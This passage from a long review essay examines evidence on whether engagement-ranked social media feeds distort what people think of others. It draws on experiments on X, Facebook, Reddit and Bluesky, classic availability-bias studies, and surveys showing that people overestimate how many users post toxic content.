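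One alternative moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. A second also moved down insults and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. A fourth added articles from 95 credible news organisations. The fifth, called "Challenging Stereotypes", replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took a typically conservative position, or the other way round.

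Averaged across all five rankings, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale, because people felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The researchers' broader index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. Only two rankings had a clear effect individually. One added news, and the other moved constructive posts up and outrage down.

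"Challenging Stereotypes" is the most interesting of the five here because it tries to correct the impression that everyone on the other side fits the caricature. It had no clear effect on polarization, and people who got it reported a slightly worse experience of social media. Perhaps they saw atypical opponents as exceptions, or perhaps they missed the posts it replaced.

Stray and colleagues also asked people how much support for political violence they thought there was, which is close to a direct measure of norm misperception. The new rankings didn't change the answers. They did raise general trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, and general trust reflects beliefs about people in general more directly than ratings of a political party do. But trust doesn't seem to have been one of the ten main outcomes the team committed to in advance. A team that tests many secondary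 outcomes will find some changes by chance, so the trust result needs to be replicated.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

The experiment that comes closest to testing the typical-person link took place on Bluesky, a site much like Twitter that lets outsiders build feeds. William Brady, who also led several of the outrage studies described earlier, ran it with ten colleagues, and *Nature* published it in 2026. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the November 2024 election.

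Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes three feeds tested on Bluesky. The first was chronological. The second ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Facebook. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post a lot. Participants answered weekly questions about the conversation on the site, hostility between the parties and how much they liked using Bluesky.

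The researchers also analysed about 20 million posts to find out what people on the site were writing, regardless of what any feed showed. Audits that use a chronological feed as their only baseline can't measure this. Nearly a quarter of posts used political language and 6% were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Almost 16% contained language that was moral, emotional or about the user's own group, which Brady expects to attract attention.

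#### What the ranking added

The engagement-ranked feed had more of every kind of contentious post than the chronological one. The biggest increases were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% increase after the election for political posts alone, so the figure of nearly 80% may mainly reflect outrage.

If the chronological feed was 25% political, like the site as a whole, an increase of 57.3% would make the ranked feed about 39% political. By the formula given earlier, a moderate preference for political posts would be enough to produce this change, making them about 1.9 times as likely to appear as other posts.

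Brady's team built the ranking themselves, so they knew what it rewarded and could be sure it didn't change during the experiment. But they tested an imitation of a commercial feed. A company with billions of recorded reactions can predict engagement much better, so its feed could have a stronger bias, or a weaker one if the company also penalises posts that users report or hide.

#### What users came to believe

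People with the engagement-ranked feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did, particularly after the election. Kellogg Insight says that people with the engagement-ranked feed overestimated the hostility. Northwestern calls the increase significant but doesn't give its size.

This is the best evidence so far that ranking by engagement distorts what people think others are like. However, the question was about the user's own network. Bluesky leans left, and most people follow accounts that share their politics, so many participants were probably judging their allies. They came to overestimate how much people on their own side hated Republicans. The result doesn't show whether they also came to think worse of the typical Republican, which is the effect that would be expected from posts about foolish opponents.

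The team also asked people how acceptable they thought others found toxic posts. The engagement-ranked feed made these judgements less accurate, but in a direction the researchers hadn't expected. The obvious prediction is that someone who sees a lot of abuse will conclude that people around them don't mind it.

Northwestern's two accounts of that direction conflict. The university's news release quotes Brady saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which means they thought others were more tolerant of those posts than others really were. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was.

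The second version is more likely to be right. The first matches the obvious prediction, so it wouldn't have surprised anyone. Brady's explanation also fits only the second. He told Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often attract objections, so users "see a bunch of fighting" and infer that their network disapproves.

If so, people with the engagement-ranked feed wrongly thought that many people around them were hostile to the other party and that many objected to nastiness. Someone could reasonably draw both conclusions from a feed full of arguments, since each argument includes an offender and many critics.

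Posts that show others as foolish usually come with this kind of criticism. When a friend quotes an absurd opinion to mock it, the viewer learns that one person holds the opinion and that several others find it ridiculous. The viewer might overestimate how many people hold absurd opinions without thinking that those opinions are becoming respectable. Brady's team didn't test this, but their result is a reason not to assume that whatever fills a feed will seem normal to the person reading it.

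#### What the third feed changed

People who got the "diversified extremity" feed saw less outrage and toxicity than people with the engagement-ranked one, and judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. It is unclear how much of this came from making the most extreme users less prominent. According to Kellogg Insight, the feed did only that and made no decisions about content, but Northwestern says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If the feed directly demoted toxic posts, people saw less toxicity because it was designed to show them less.

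The feeds made no significant difference to what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly any participants reacted to toxic posts, or to moral and emotional ones, whichever feed they had. Brady concludes that small groups at the edges of the network write most of the extreme posts and supply most of the reactions to them. This supports the earlier suspicion that a few enthusiasts produce many of the high engagement counts. It also means that a ranking can fill people's feeds with kinds of posts they never react to.

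### Why feeds change more than attitudes

| Experiment | People and length | Change in what people saw | Change in attitudes or beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Over 20,000 on each; three months | Chronological feed: more political posts, fewer uncivil ones on Facebook | None detected |
| X, 2023 | 4,965; seven weeks | Ranked feed: 20% more conservative posts, 58% fewer from news organisations | Opinions moved 0.12 SD when ranking was switched on; no change in affective polarization |
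| X, 2024 | 1,256; ten days | Hostile posts cut by 91% or raised by 23% | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 9,386; six months | Five alternative rankings | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Bluesky, 2024 | 2,000; eight weeks | Ranked feed: outrage and political posts up 37%, later nearly 80% | Network seemed more hostile to the other party |

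Researchers can easily change a feed by half, but shifting people's attitudes by even a few hundredths of a standard deviation takes months. Part of the reason is that posts can be counted almost exactly, while a person asked twice how warmly they feel towards Republicans may give answers ten degrees apart even if their feelings haven't changed. This noise hides small effects unless the sample is very large.

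People also bring years of earlier impressions to the experiment. Suppose someone has scrolled through 200 posts a day for five years and 9% were egregious, as in the earlier example. They have seen about 33,000 egregious posts out of 365,000. A researcher then gives them a feed with only 1% egregious posts for six weeks, which adds 84 egregious posts and 8,316 others. The egregious share of all the posts they have seen falls from 9% to 8.8%. Recent posts probably affect their beliefs more than old ones, but the ones they remember best may well be old.

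A trial also changes only part of what a person sees. Stray and colleagues couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so participants might still see their usual feed there. Trials also don't change what people see and hear from friends, television and other sites.

The choice of question also matters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship and affective polarization may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. A Democrat who rates their warmth toward Republicans at 15 degrees out of 100 could come to believe that twice as many Republicans are fools and still answer 15. Estimates of what other people think may be easier to change, and the Bluesky experiment, which asked for such estimates, found a change. But the six-month trial asked about support for violence and found no change, so this explanation is only a guess.

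Walter Quattrociocchi, another computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, explains the mixed results differently. He says experiments that adjust how much people see of each political side often do little, while those that target hostility have a measurable effect. That fits the contrast between the Meta test and Piccardi and colleagues' result. Differences between platforms and years could also explain it. Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* quotes a warning from Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker that what was true of Twitter four years ago "might not be relevant to X today". Tucker had worked on the Meta test.

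Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because less polarized people share less polarizing material, and because creators, who still write for the usual ranking during a trial, would adapt to the new one. An experiment that hid toxic posts, described below, gives some support to the first reason. People who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, so their followers presumably saw a little less too.

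Adaptation could also undermine the new ranking. People who earn money from rage bait would look for versions that it lets through, but a six-month trial with a few thousand people gives them no reason to try. The effects in the shorter trials may also be larger than usual, because most of those trials took place during an election campaign among people who follow politics.

None of these experiments scored posts for whether they made somebody look foolish, and none reported a measure of whether people thought society was getting worse. The closest evidence on beliefs about social change is the rise in general trust in the six-month trial, but a person can trust others a little more and still believe that people used to be better.

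### Whether calmer feeds cost engagement

A company would have little reason to change its ranking if people left as a result. The most direct evidence that they might leave comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022; latest revision May 2026), in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (ProMarket, 2025), written by one of the researchers, reports 742 participants and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile.

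People whose extension hid toxic posts spent less time on the three sites, looked at fewer posts and saw fewer adverts. They also moved some of their time to other social media, where the extension didn't work. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found that toxic content made people curious, which increased engagement. Curiosity, as distinct from anger or loyalty, is probably a common motive for engaging with foolish posts, since many people will open the replies to an absurd opinion just to see what happened.

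The results on X are less consistent. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts down. According to ScienceBlog's account of the published version, people spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, although they reacted to a slightly higher proportion of what they saw. The later version should carry more weight, and it suggests that moving hostile posts down modestly reduces overall engagement.

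Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but increased time on X by 19. They argue that X, at least, could reduce polarization without losing users' attention. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, is less impressed, noting that engagement still fell on two of the three platforms. Both descriptions are accurate. Someone who used all three sites would spend about 15 seconds less on them a day. They would hardly notice this, but it might matter to a company that shows adverts to billions of people.

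The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the researchers don't know why X was different. X's own ranking may be worse at holding people's attention, which would leave more room for improvement. The posts a ranking adds may also matter as much as those it removes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues only removed posts, whereas most of Stray and colleagues' rankings replaced them with others.

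A short test may also exaggerate how much a change reduces engagement. Nieman Lab reported in 2023 that, according to people who work at platforms, engagement sometimes drops after a well-meant change and then slowly recovers, but companies usually cancel the test before it recovers. The six-month trial should have been long enough for a recovery, and average time on Facebook was still lower, though an average over the whole period could hide a late improvement.

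Spending more time on a feed doesn't mean people enjoy it more. On Bluesky, people with the "diversified extremity" feed said after the election that they enjoyed the site more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did. In the six-month trial, people reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, mainly because of the ones that added news and challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved outrage down didn't worsen people's experience, and it was one of the two that clearly reduced polarization.

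Some users now choose such a feed. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes MySky, a Bluesky feed that ranks posts partly by whether they are constructive, and says that more than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August. This shows some demand, but not that the average Facebook user would stay, since people who look for a constructive feed are the most likely to enjoy it.

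Hiding toxic posts may make some people feel worse. In a six-week trial with 664 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users. Those users' symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. The six-month trial found no effect on well-being, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

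The researchers suggest two possible causes, loneliness and a drop in how users rated their own morals compared with other people's. If the second is right, seeing strangers behave badly had been making users feel better about themselves, which would be some of the first experimental evidence for the motive of superiority. It would also mean that these users' opinion of other people, relative to themselves, had depended partly on how much bad behaviour their feeds showed them.

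## Laboratory experiments on judging people from skewed samples

A field experiment can show that one feed leaves people with a worse opinion of others than another feed does, but it rarely shows how they formed that opinion. In a laboratory, researchers control what each participant sees, so they can compare participants' estimates with the correct answer and change one thing at a time. Psychologists were running such experiments with lists of names decades before ranked feeds existed.

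### Judging how common something is from memory

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recordings of 39 names, one every two seconds. Each recording named either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 99 people said whether they had heard more men's or women's names, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

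Another 86 people wrote down every name they could remember. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Famous names made up 49% of the list but 59% of the names recalled, so anyone who judged the list from memory would wrongly conclude that most of the names were famous.

The list was almost evenly balanced, so a fairly small bias was enough to change the answer. The experiment doesn't show that people would mistake a small minority for a majority. If 9% of a feed is absurd, a similar bias might lead a user to remember the share as about 13%, which would not greatly distort their view of people.

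People don't seem to make these mistakes out of laziness. In another task, participants judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, was more common as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common as the third, but 105 of 152 participants thought most of them were more common as the first. Words that start with K are easier to think of. When Tversky and Kahneman paid people for accuracy in a version of this task, their answers were no better.

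How a question presents the examples can affect people's answers more than money does. The researchers drew six rows of symbols, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that pass through one symbol in each row. Paths with five Xs and one O are the most common, at about 40%, while paths with only Xs make up about 33%. Only 13 of 73 people saw that the mixed paths were more common, perhaps because a path of Xs is easy to trace. The researchers then described the same problem as a card game in which five sixths of the cards are marked X, and 71 of 82 people got it right.

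The diagram showed people individual examples, while the card game told them the overall proportion. A feed is much more like the diagram because it shows posts one at a time, without indicating how common each kind is among all posts.

These results don't show what people were using as evidence. Someone who remembers more famous women than obscure men might count the names they remember, or might notice only that the women's names come to mind more easily. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked 40 students to describe six or twelve occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Students found it fairly easy to produce six examples but hard to produce twelve.

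Students who had described twelve assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who had described six, at 5.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3. For unassertive acts the result was reversed, with ratings of 6.2 after twelve examples and 5.2 after six. The students apparently took the difficulty of recalling twelve assertive acts as a sign that they weren't very assertive, instead of going by the number of examples.

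The pattern in the first experiment was only marginally significant, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 158 students. The researchers expected that telling students whether other people had found the task easy would change how much they relied on ease, but it made no significant difference. In a third experiment, described by Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998), some participants were led to blame their difficulty on distracting music. They relied on the number of examples instead, and rated themselves as more assertive after recalling twelve than after recalling six.

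By this account, a user might think foolish opponents are common after remembering only one, if that one comes to mind instantly. But the students were judging themselves, whom they knew well, and psychologists dispute how reliable the method is. Replication Index's *Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* is sceptical of it. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 392 people, found that making recall easier or harder had no effect on how much people liked things they had seen alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because liking something is different from estimating how common it is.

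The claim about feeds doesn't depend on the dispute over whether people judge frequency by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. If people remember more of the striking posts than the dull ones, their estimates can be wrong either way.

### From memorable members to whole groups

In 1978 the psychologist Myron Rothbart and four colleagues studied how people form impressions of a group from its individual members. They found that people remembered extreme members better and judged them to be more numerous. If this is right, a group with ten murderers will seem to contain more criminals than a group of the same size with ten shoplifters.

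When a feed draws on a larger pool of posts, the worst post tends to be more extreme, even if bad posts are no more common. Rothbart's result suggests that people may think bad posts are more common when the ones they see are more extreme. A user who saw one appalling post a day in 2008 and now sees one far more appalling post a day might conclude that such posts have multiplied.

In a guide to a psychology textbook, the Italian publisher Zanichelli (2016) cites the study as showing that distinctive members of a group have a disproportionate effect on stereotypes. According to the guide, the impression tends to stay the same when people later meet ordinary members. A feed could therefore show many ordinary people without doing much to correct the impression left by a few strange ones.

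Expectations can also make people overestimate how often they have seen something. In research that Tversky and Kahneman review, Loren and Jean Chapman gave untrained judges drawings of people, each paired with a diagnosis of the supposed patient who drew it. The judges reported that suspicious patients had often drawn peculiar eyes, because people associate suspicion with eyes. They kept reporting such links even when the drawings they had seen showed the opposite. Similarly, a user who already thinks of the other party as hysterical may overestimate how many of its members' posts were hysterical, even without remembering any particular post well.

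According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett (1980) gave participants a hardship story about a woman on welfare. They told some participants that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group nothing about how typical she was. The story changed participants' views of welfare recipients in general, even among those told she was atypical.

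Even an accurate warning doesn't necessarily stop people from generalising, so labels may not fix the problem. A site could add "most people are not like this" under every absurd post, and readers might still generalise. Fox News Digital's corrected story about the food-stamp videos may also have come too late for some readers.

However, the experiment measured attitudes, not estimates of how many recipients were like the woman in the story. A sympathetic or unsympathetic story can change how someone feels about welfare without changing their beliefs about who receives it.

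### How angry the author was

The experiments above assume that people understand each example correctly and go wrong only when they generalise from it. William Brady and five colleagues tested that assumption in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023). They used a classifier to find people who had just tweeted about American politics, some with outrage and some without, and messaged them to ask how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) says that the tweeters answered within 15 minutes of posting. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how the tweeters had felt.

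*People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (Dolan, 2023) reports three studies with a total of 333 tweet authors and 650 observers. Each observer judged 30 tweets about subjects such as Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the Supreme Court and the 2020 election. The observers thought the authors had been more outraged than the authors said they were. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way, so they weren't just reading every emotion as stronger than it was.

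The gap has at least two possible explanations. Observers may read too much anger into ordinary political writing, or authors may write more angrily than they feel, in which case an observer could read the tweet correctly and still misjudge how angry its author was. Brady told Dolan that exaggeration by authors didn't seem to explain the whole effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations.

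A third possibility is that the authors' reports of anger were too low. Furious people may be less willing to answer a stranger's questionnaire, and even a few minutes gives them time to calm down. The authors who replied may therefore have been calmer than others who wrote equally angry tweets.

Observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. Brady suspects that they see so many posts by highly political users that they come to expect outrage and then see it in whatever they read next. If so, a skewed feed would affect how people read individual posts as well as how common they think angry posts are. But this is a correlation, and people who tend to see anger everywhere may also be more drawn to political social media.

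Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in these three studies. The reported effects remained after he corrected it. His reanalysis largely rules out a mistake in the calculations, but not the possibility that the authors who replied were unusually calm.

#### From single tweets to a whole network

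In two further experiments, Brady's team tested whether misreading individuals changes what people think of a group. Participants saw an artificial Twitter feed and judged how outraged the network was overall. Those whose feed was designed to cause more overestimation thought the network was much more outraged. They also saw its members as more extreme and as disliking the other party more. Northwestern University reports that participants reached this conclusion by focusing on a few particularly outraged tweets.

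Accounts of the experiments describe the feeds differently. Northwestern says that one feed had more outraged tweets and the other more neutral ones. Silver (2023), in *SIPPS 2023 Journal Club*, says that the researchers sorted tweets by how far earlier observers had overestimated the author's outrage, as do Dolan and Carriere. Both descriptions could be true, since the tweets that people misread most may also have looked the angriest. In that case, participants who called their network more outraged were partly describing what they had seen accurately.

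Participants also rated how appropriate it would be to post some new tweets. Those who had seen the feed with more overestimated outrage were more accepting of outraged tweets, but Silver points out that they still rated them as less appropriate than neutral ones. The feed narrowed the gap between the two ratings without making outrage seem normal. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement-ranked feed probably made people think that others were less tolerant of toxic posts. The results may differ because a real feed also shows people objecting, or because outrage and toxicity are different things.

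Goldenberg and Willer (2023), in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, distinguish three ways emotion can be exaggerated. People may express more emotion than they feel, readers may see more emotion than the author expressed, and readers may then overestimate the emotion of the whole group. These errors could compound. If each added 20%, for example, a group would seem 73% angrier than it was. The errors can occur without a ranking model, but a model that chose the angriest posts would add another.

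### What people learn from simulated feeds

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* comes closer to testing the effect of ranking itself. In four preregistered studies with 7,295 people in total, the researchers built a simulated social media site and ranked its posts by either active engagement, such as likes and shares, or passive engagement, which generally means reading or lingering on a post. They then asked participants how common various kinds of post were.

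The rankings favoured political posts that were moral, emotional and supportive of the participant's own side. Participants who saw these feeds overestimated how often people posted such things, and those who overestimated it more also said they were more likely to post similar things themselves. In this setting, ranking by engagement caused the kind of misjudgement of others that the typical-person link describes. But the posts weren't chosen for making anyone look foolish, and participants misjudged how people post rather than what they are like.

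People who say they intend to post more may also not do so, since it is easy to tell a researcher that one might post something. On Bluesky, eight weeks with different feeds made no significant difference to what people posted.

The researchers also tested a bridging algorithm, which promotes posts that people on both sides like. It reduced moral, emotional and partisan content as intended, but participants then underestimated how common some of that content was. On Bluesky, almost 16% of posts contained such language. If these posts made up only 5% of a bridging feed, a user who assumed the feed was representative would think they were about a third as common as they really were.

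A calmer feed is therefore not necessarily more accurate. Someone who spent a year reading only posts that both sides like might be badly surprised by an election result. Still, most people would presumably rather underestimate other people's hostility than overestimate it, and society may well be better off if they do.

People may also be poor judges of which feeds mislead them. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues that compared engagement ranking with other methods, including bridging. Participants with the personalised engagement ranking formed more polarised and less accurate beliefs than those with any other algorithm tested, yet they rated their feed as more "insightful". The study was about the accuracy of beliefs in general, not opinions of other people,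 but it still gives reason to doubt that users would notice a misleading feed and switch to a better one.

### Feeds that people skew by themselves

A feed can become skewed before any model ranks it, because people choose what to share. Alice Jang and Viswanath Venkatesh of Virginia Tech studied this choice in six experiments published in 2026. According to Straight Arrow's *Does social media make you feel bad?*, participants read about monsters attacking a city, with some kinds of attack common and others rare. They shared the rarest kinds most often. Since nobody has experienced a monster attack, the researchers could control exactly how common each kind seemed.

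Jang and Venkatesh call the result "rareness bias diffusion", because the preference for rare stories compounds as each person shares from what others have already shared. If 1% of stories are about something rare, and people are three times as likely to pass those on, they would make up about 3% of what circulates after one round of sharing, 8% after two and 21% after three. A person at the end of that chain would see rare events in about a fifth of their feed, even if the feed were chronological.

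This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. People in the experiments preferred to share the kinds of story they had seen least, so they should have become less keen to share a rare kind as it became common in their feeds. The growth of the skew would then slow before rare stories dominated the feeds. This limit may apply less to posts about foolish people, because users who have already seen many ridiculous opinions may still want to share one that is ridiculous in a new way.

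Other evidence suggests that rarity isn't the main reason people share things. PsyPost's *What drives us to share info* reports research in which people shared tweets that matched their politics more often than tweets that didn't, whether or not the content was new. This preference is compatible with a preference for new content, since a post about a foolish opponent is new in its details and also confirms what the person sharing it already believed.

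Huang, Ji and Lin (*Algorithms vs. Peers*, 2025) ran a field experiment with over 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. Friends' shares exposed users to more novel content than the algorithm did, but users engaged with novel content more when the algorithm had chosen it. They generally preferred content that repeated what they already knew, which is some evidence against a strong preference for rare events. However, novel content isn't necessarily about rare events, and people may like to read one kind of content and share another.

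The experiments show that people can skew a feed without help from a ranking model, but a ranking model could still make the skew worse, or correct some of it by giving more weight to ordinary posts. They don't support Jang's stronger claim, made to Straight Arrow, that this bias is something "we simply cannot fix with technology." Jang gives the example of the "Tide Pod challenge", a scare about teenagers eating laundry detergent for online attention, and says that only about 80 of them did it. Displaying that number next to each video might have reassured many parents, although Hamill and colleagues' result suggests that it wouldn't have reassured everyone.

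### Three explanations for the same mistake

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2% of all posts are absurd, but a ranking makes each of them five times as likely to appear as another post, so they fill 9% of a user's feed. The user then thinks that at least 9% of all posts are absurd. The user could have made this mistake in three quite different ways.

Users may remember absurd posts as more common than they were in the feed, because people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall it (the availability heuristic). This could mislead even someone whose feed was a random sample.

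Alternatively, the user may remember the feed accurately and know that it is selected, but fail to account for the selection. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* argues that this failure is general, because people can learn about the world only from samples, the samples are usually biased, and people lack the ability to understand and correct for how a sample came about. The article treats memories as samples too, so on this view a person who judges by what comes to mind is also failing to correct for how their memory selected it.

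The last possibility is that the user reasons well but can't know how the feed was selected. Reversing the earlier formula gives the true share of absurd posts, p, from their share of the feed, q, and the factor by which the ranking favours them, k:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

If q is 9%, the true share is 1% when k is 10 and 9% when k is 1. X doesn't publish k for absurd posts, and probably nobody there knows it. A sensible user can conclude only that the true share is probably somewhat lower than 9%.

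Dasaratha and He (2022) show mathematically that a population can come to hold false beliefs even when everyone reasons soundly. In their model, rational users each get one story directly, see a sample of stories that earlier users shared, and decide which to pass on. If the feed shows more of the widely shared stories, users can pool what they know more quickly. But the system can also settle into a state where most shared stories are wrong, because people who see wrong stories reasonably believe them and share more of them. The stories in the model are either true or false, so it doesn't directly represent videos of foolish strangers that are genuine but unrepresentative.

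The experiments above support different explanations. Tversky and Kahneman's list of names points to memory, since people were asked only about the list they had heard and there was no hidden filter to correct for. Hamill and colleagues' result looks more like a failure to account for selection, because participants were told that the woman was atypical and generalised from her anyway. They may not have believed what they were told, though.

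The bridging result is hard to explain by memory alone. If people overestimated partisan posts only because such posts are easier to remember, a feed with fewer of them should have led to a smaller overestimate, but participants underestimated them instead. Participants seem to have taken each feed to be roughly representative, perhaps because they ignored the selection or knew too little about it to correct for it.

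An experiment could distinguish between the three explanations by controlling what people have to remember and what they know about the filter. The table shows the answers each explanation predicts when people are asked what share of all of a site's posts are absurd. The true share is always 2%.

| What participants see | Skewed memory | Ignoring selection | Sound reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
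| 100 random posts, 2 of them absurd | Over 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 ranked posts, 9 of them absurd, with a running count on screen | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| The same ranked posts and count, and the strength of the filter | 2% | 9% | 2% |

The random sample tests memory, because there is no filter to ignore. The running count removes the need to remember, so an answer of 9% from someone who has been told exactly how the filter works would be a clear sign of ignoring selection. Most simulated feeds resemble the middle row without the count, so they can show that people are wrong but not whether the cause is poor memory or ignoring selection.

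Some people might fail the last test because they can't do the arithmetic. To check for this, researchers could give everyone the same problem about coloured marbles, with a machine that picks red ones five times as often as other colours. Anyone who corrects for the machine but not for the feed understands the arithmetic but isn't applying it to people.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the problem is memory, it would help to show fewer of the most extreme posts or to tell users how many they had seen. If users reason soundly from too little information, publishing how strongly the feed filters posts might be enough. But if they ignore selection even when they know about it, disclosure would do little, and a site would have to change the feed or, as some survey researchers have tried, tell people the correct figures.

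### From a laboratory list to a daily feed

Laboratory experiments may make people look more gullible than they are. When a researcher shows someone 30 tweets and asks about the average user, that person can reasonably assume the tweets are a fair selection, since there would otherwise be little point in asking. Participants often have no other information. X users have at least some reason to suspect that the posts they see were picked to get a reaction, and may give them less weight.

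People also bring other knowledge to a real feed. Many Democrats, for example, have a Republican colleague who seems sane. In an experiment with an invented group, such as monsters attacking a city, participants have only a few examples to go on, so those examples should change their minds more than the same examples would in ordinary life. This difference would be smaller for groups that a user never meets.

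On the other hand, a laboratory session is much shorter than years of scrolling. The recording of 39 names lasted 78 seconds. Memory has far more time to distort a feed that someone read last month, and habits such as expecting outrage would take time to form. People at home also choose which posts to read. A user who reads only the absurd ones skews an already skewed sample further, whereas a participant asked to rate each tweet has to read the dull ones too.

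Showing posts out of context could bias the results in either direction. In Brady's study, observers judged emotion from the wording alone. On Twitter, they might have known that the author always writes that way, and they would also have seen the replies, which could make a mild remark look like part of a fight. Experiments outside social media can still show that people are capable of an error and what triggers it, so Silver seems too pessimistic in asking, in a set of slides, whether they can reveal anything meaningful about reactions on social media. But the size of the error in a laboratory is a poor guide to its size in daily use.

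Researchers could measure this error in everyday use with a browser extension like those auditors have already used. The extension would record a user's feed for a week, and raters would mark the posts that made someone look foolish. The user would then estimate the share of such posts in their feed and on the whole site. Comparing the first estimate with the recorded feed would show how accurately the user remembered it. If the user remembered it accurately but thought the rest of the site had the same share, the mistake would have to come from failing to account for how the feed selects posts.

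## Surveys that compare beliefs about others with the facts

Surveys measure how wrong people are about others after years of ordinary scrolling, without a researcher choosing the posts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) compared people's guesses with figures from earlier studies that had counted what users posted. They questioned 1,090 American adults in three surveys between June 2023 and April 2024. The questions were about toxic comments and false news, not posts that show others as foolish, though a toxic comment is often the kind of bad conduct that such posts display.

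### Guesses and counts

In the first survey, 295 people read how a study of Reddit had identified severely toxic comments. They then guessed what share of active accounts the study had found posting at least one such comment in 18 months. The average guess was 38% and the median was 30%, but the study had found 3.1%. In the second survey, the average guess was 45%, and 177 of 185 people guessed too high. Across all three surveys, the average guess was about 41%, or 13 times the measured share.

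People in the first survey also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, when the measured share was 8.5%, and that 37% had shared ten or more false articles, when the measured share was less than 0.5%. The abstract of an earlier version, *People Overestimate How Many Social Media Users Post Harmful Content*, gives 33% instead of 47%, which is still far above the measured 8.5%.

People were much closer when they estimated how much of Reddit's content the toxic accounts wrote. They said 38%, and the measured figure was 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may see about as much toxic content as they expect, but overestimate how many users wrote it. The figures don't really support this, because the 33% covers everything those accounts wrote, and only 0.8% of all Reddit comments were toxic. People also estimated that about 38% of accounts were toxic, so they may have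 assumed that toxic accounts post as much as others do, and been nearly right about the share of content by luck.

### Where the 3% and the 8.5% come from

The Reddit figure comes from Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*. They scored comments from January 2020 to June 2021 with Perspective, a Google tool that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. To choose a threshold, they compared the tool with human ratings of 16,000 comments. They judged only its "severe toxicity" score, with a cut-off of 0.9, accurate enough to use. The raters agreed with 75% of the flags it produced. The researchers then counted every account that had posted at least one comment above the cut-off.

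A threshold this high avoids labeling harmless comments as toxic, but it misses most toxic ones. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it caught only about 1% of the comments that most raters had called at least moderately toxic. The 3.1% is therefore a low estimate of the share of people who have ever been nasty on Reddit, though not a hundred times too low, because someone who posts many toxic comments is more likely to have at least one caught.

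Lee and colleagues recounted the accounts with lower thresholds and compared the results with the average guess of 41%.

| Threshold | Accounts with at least one comment above it | Overestimate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 38 |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 28 |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 8 |

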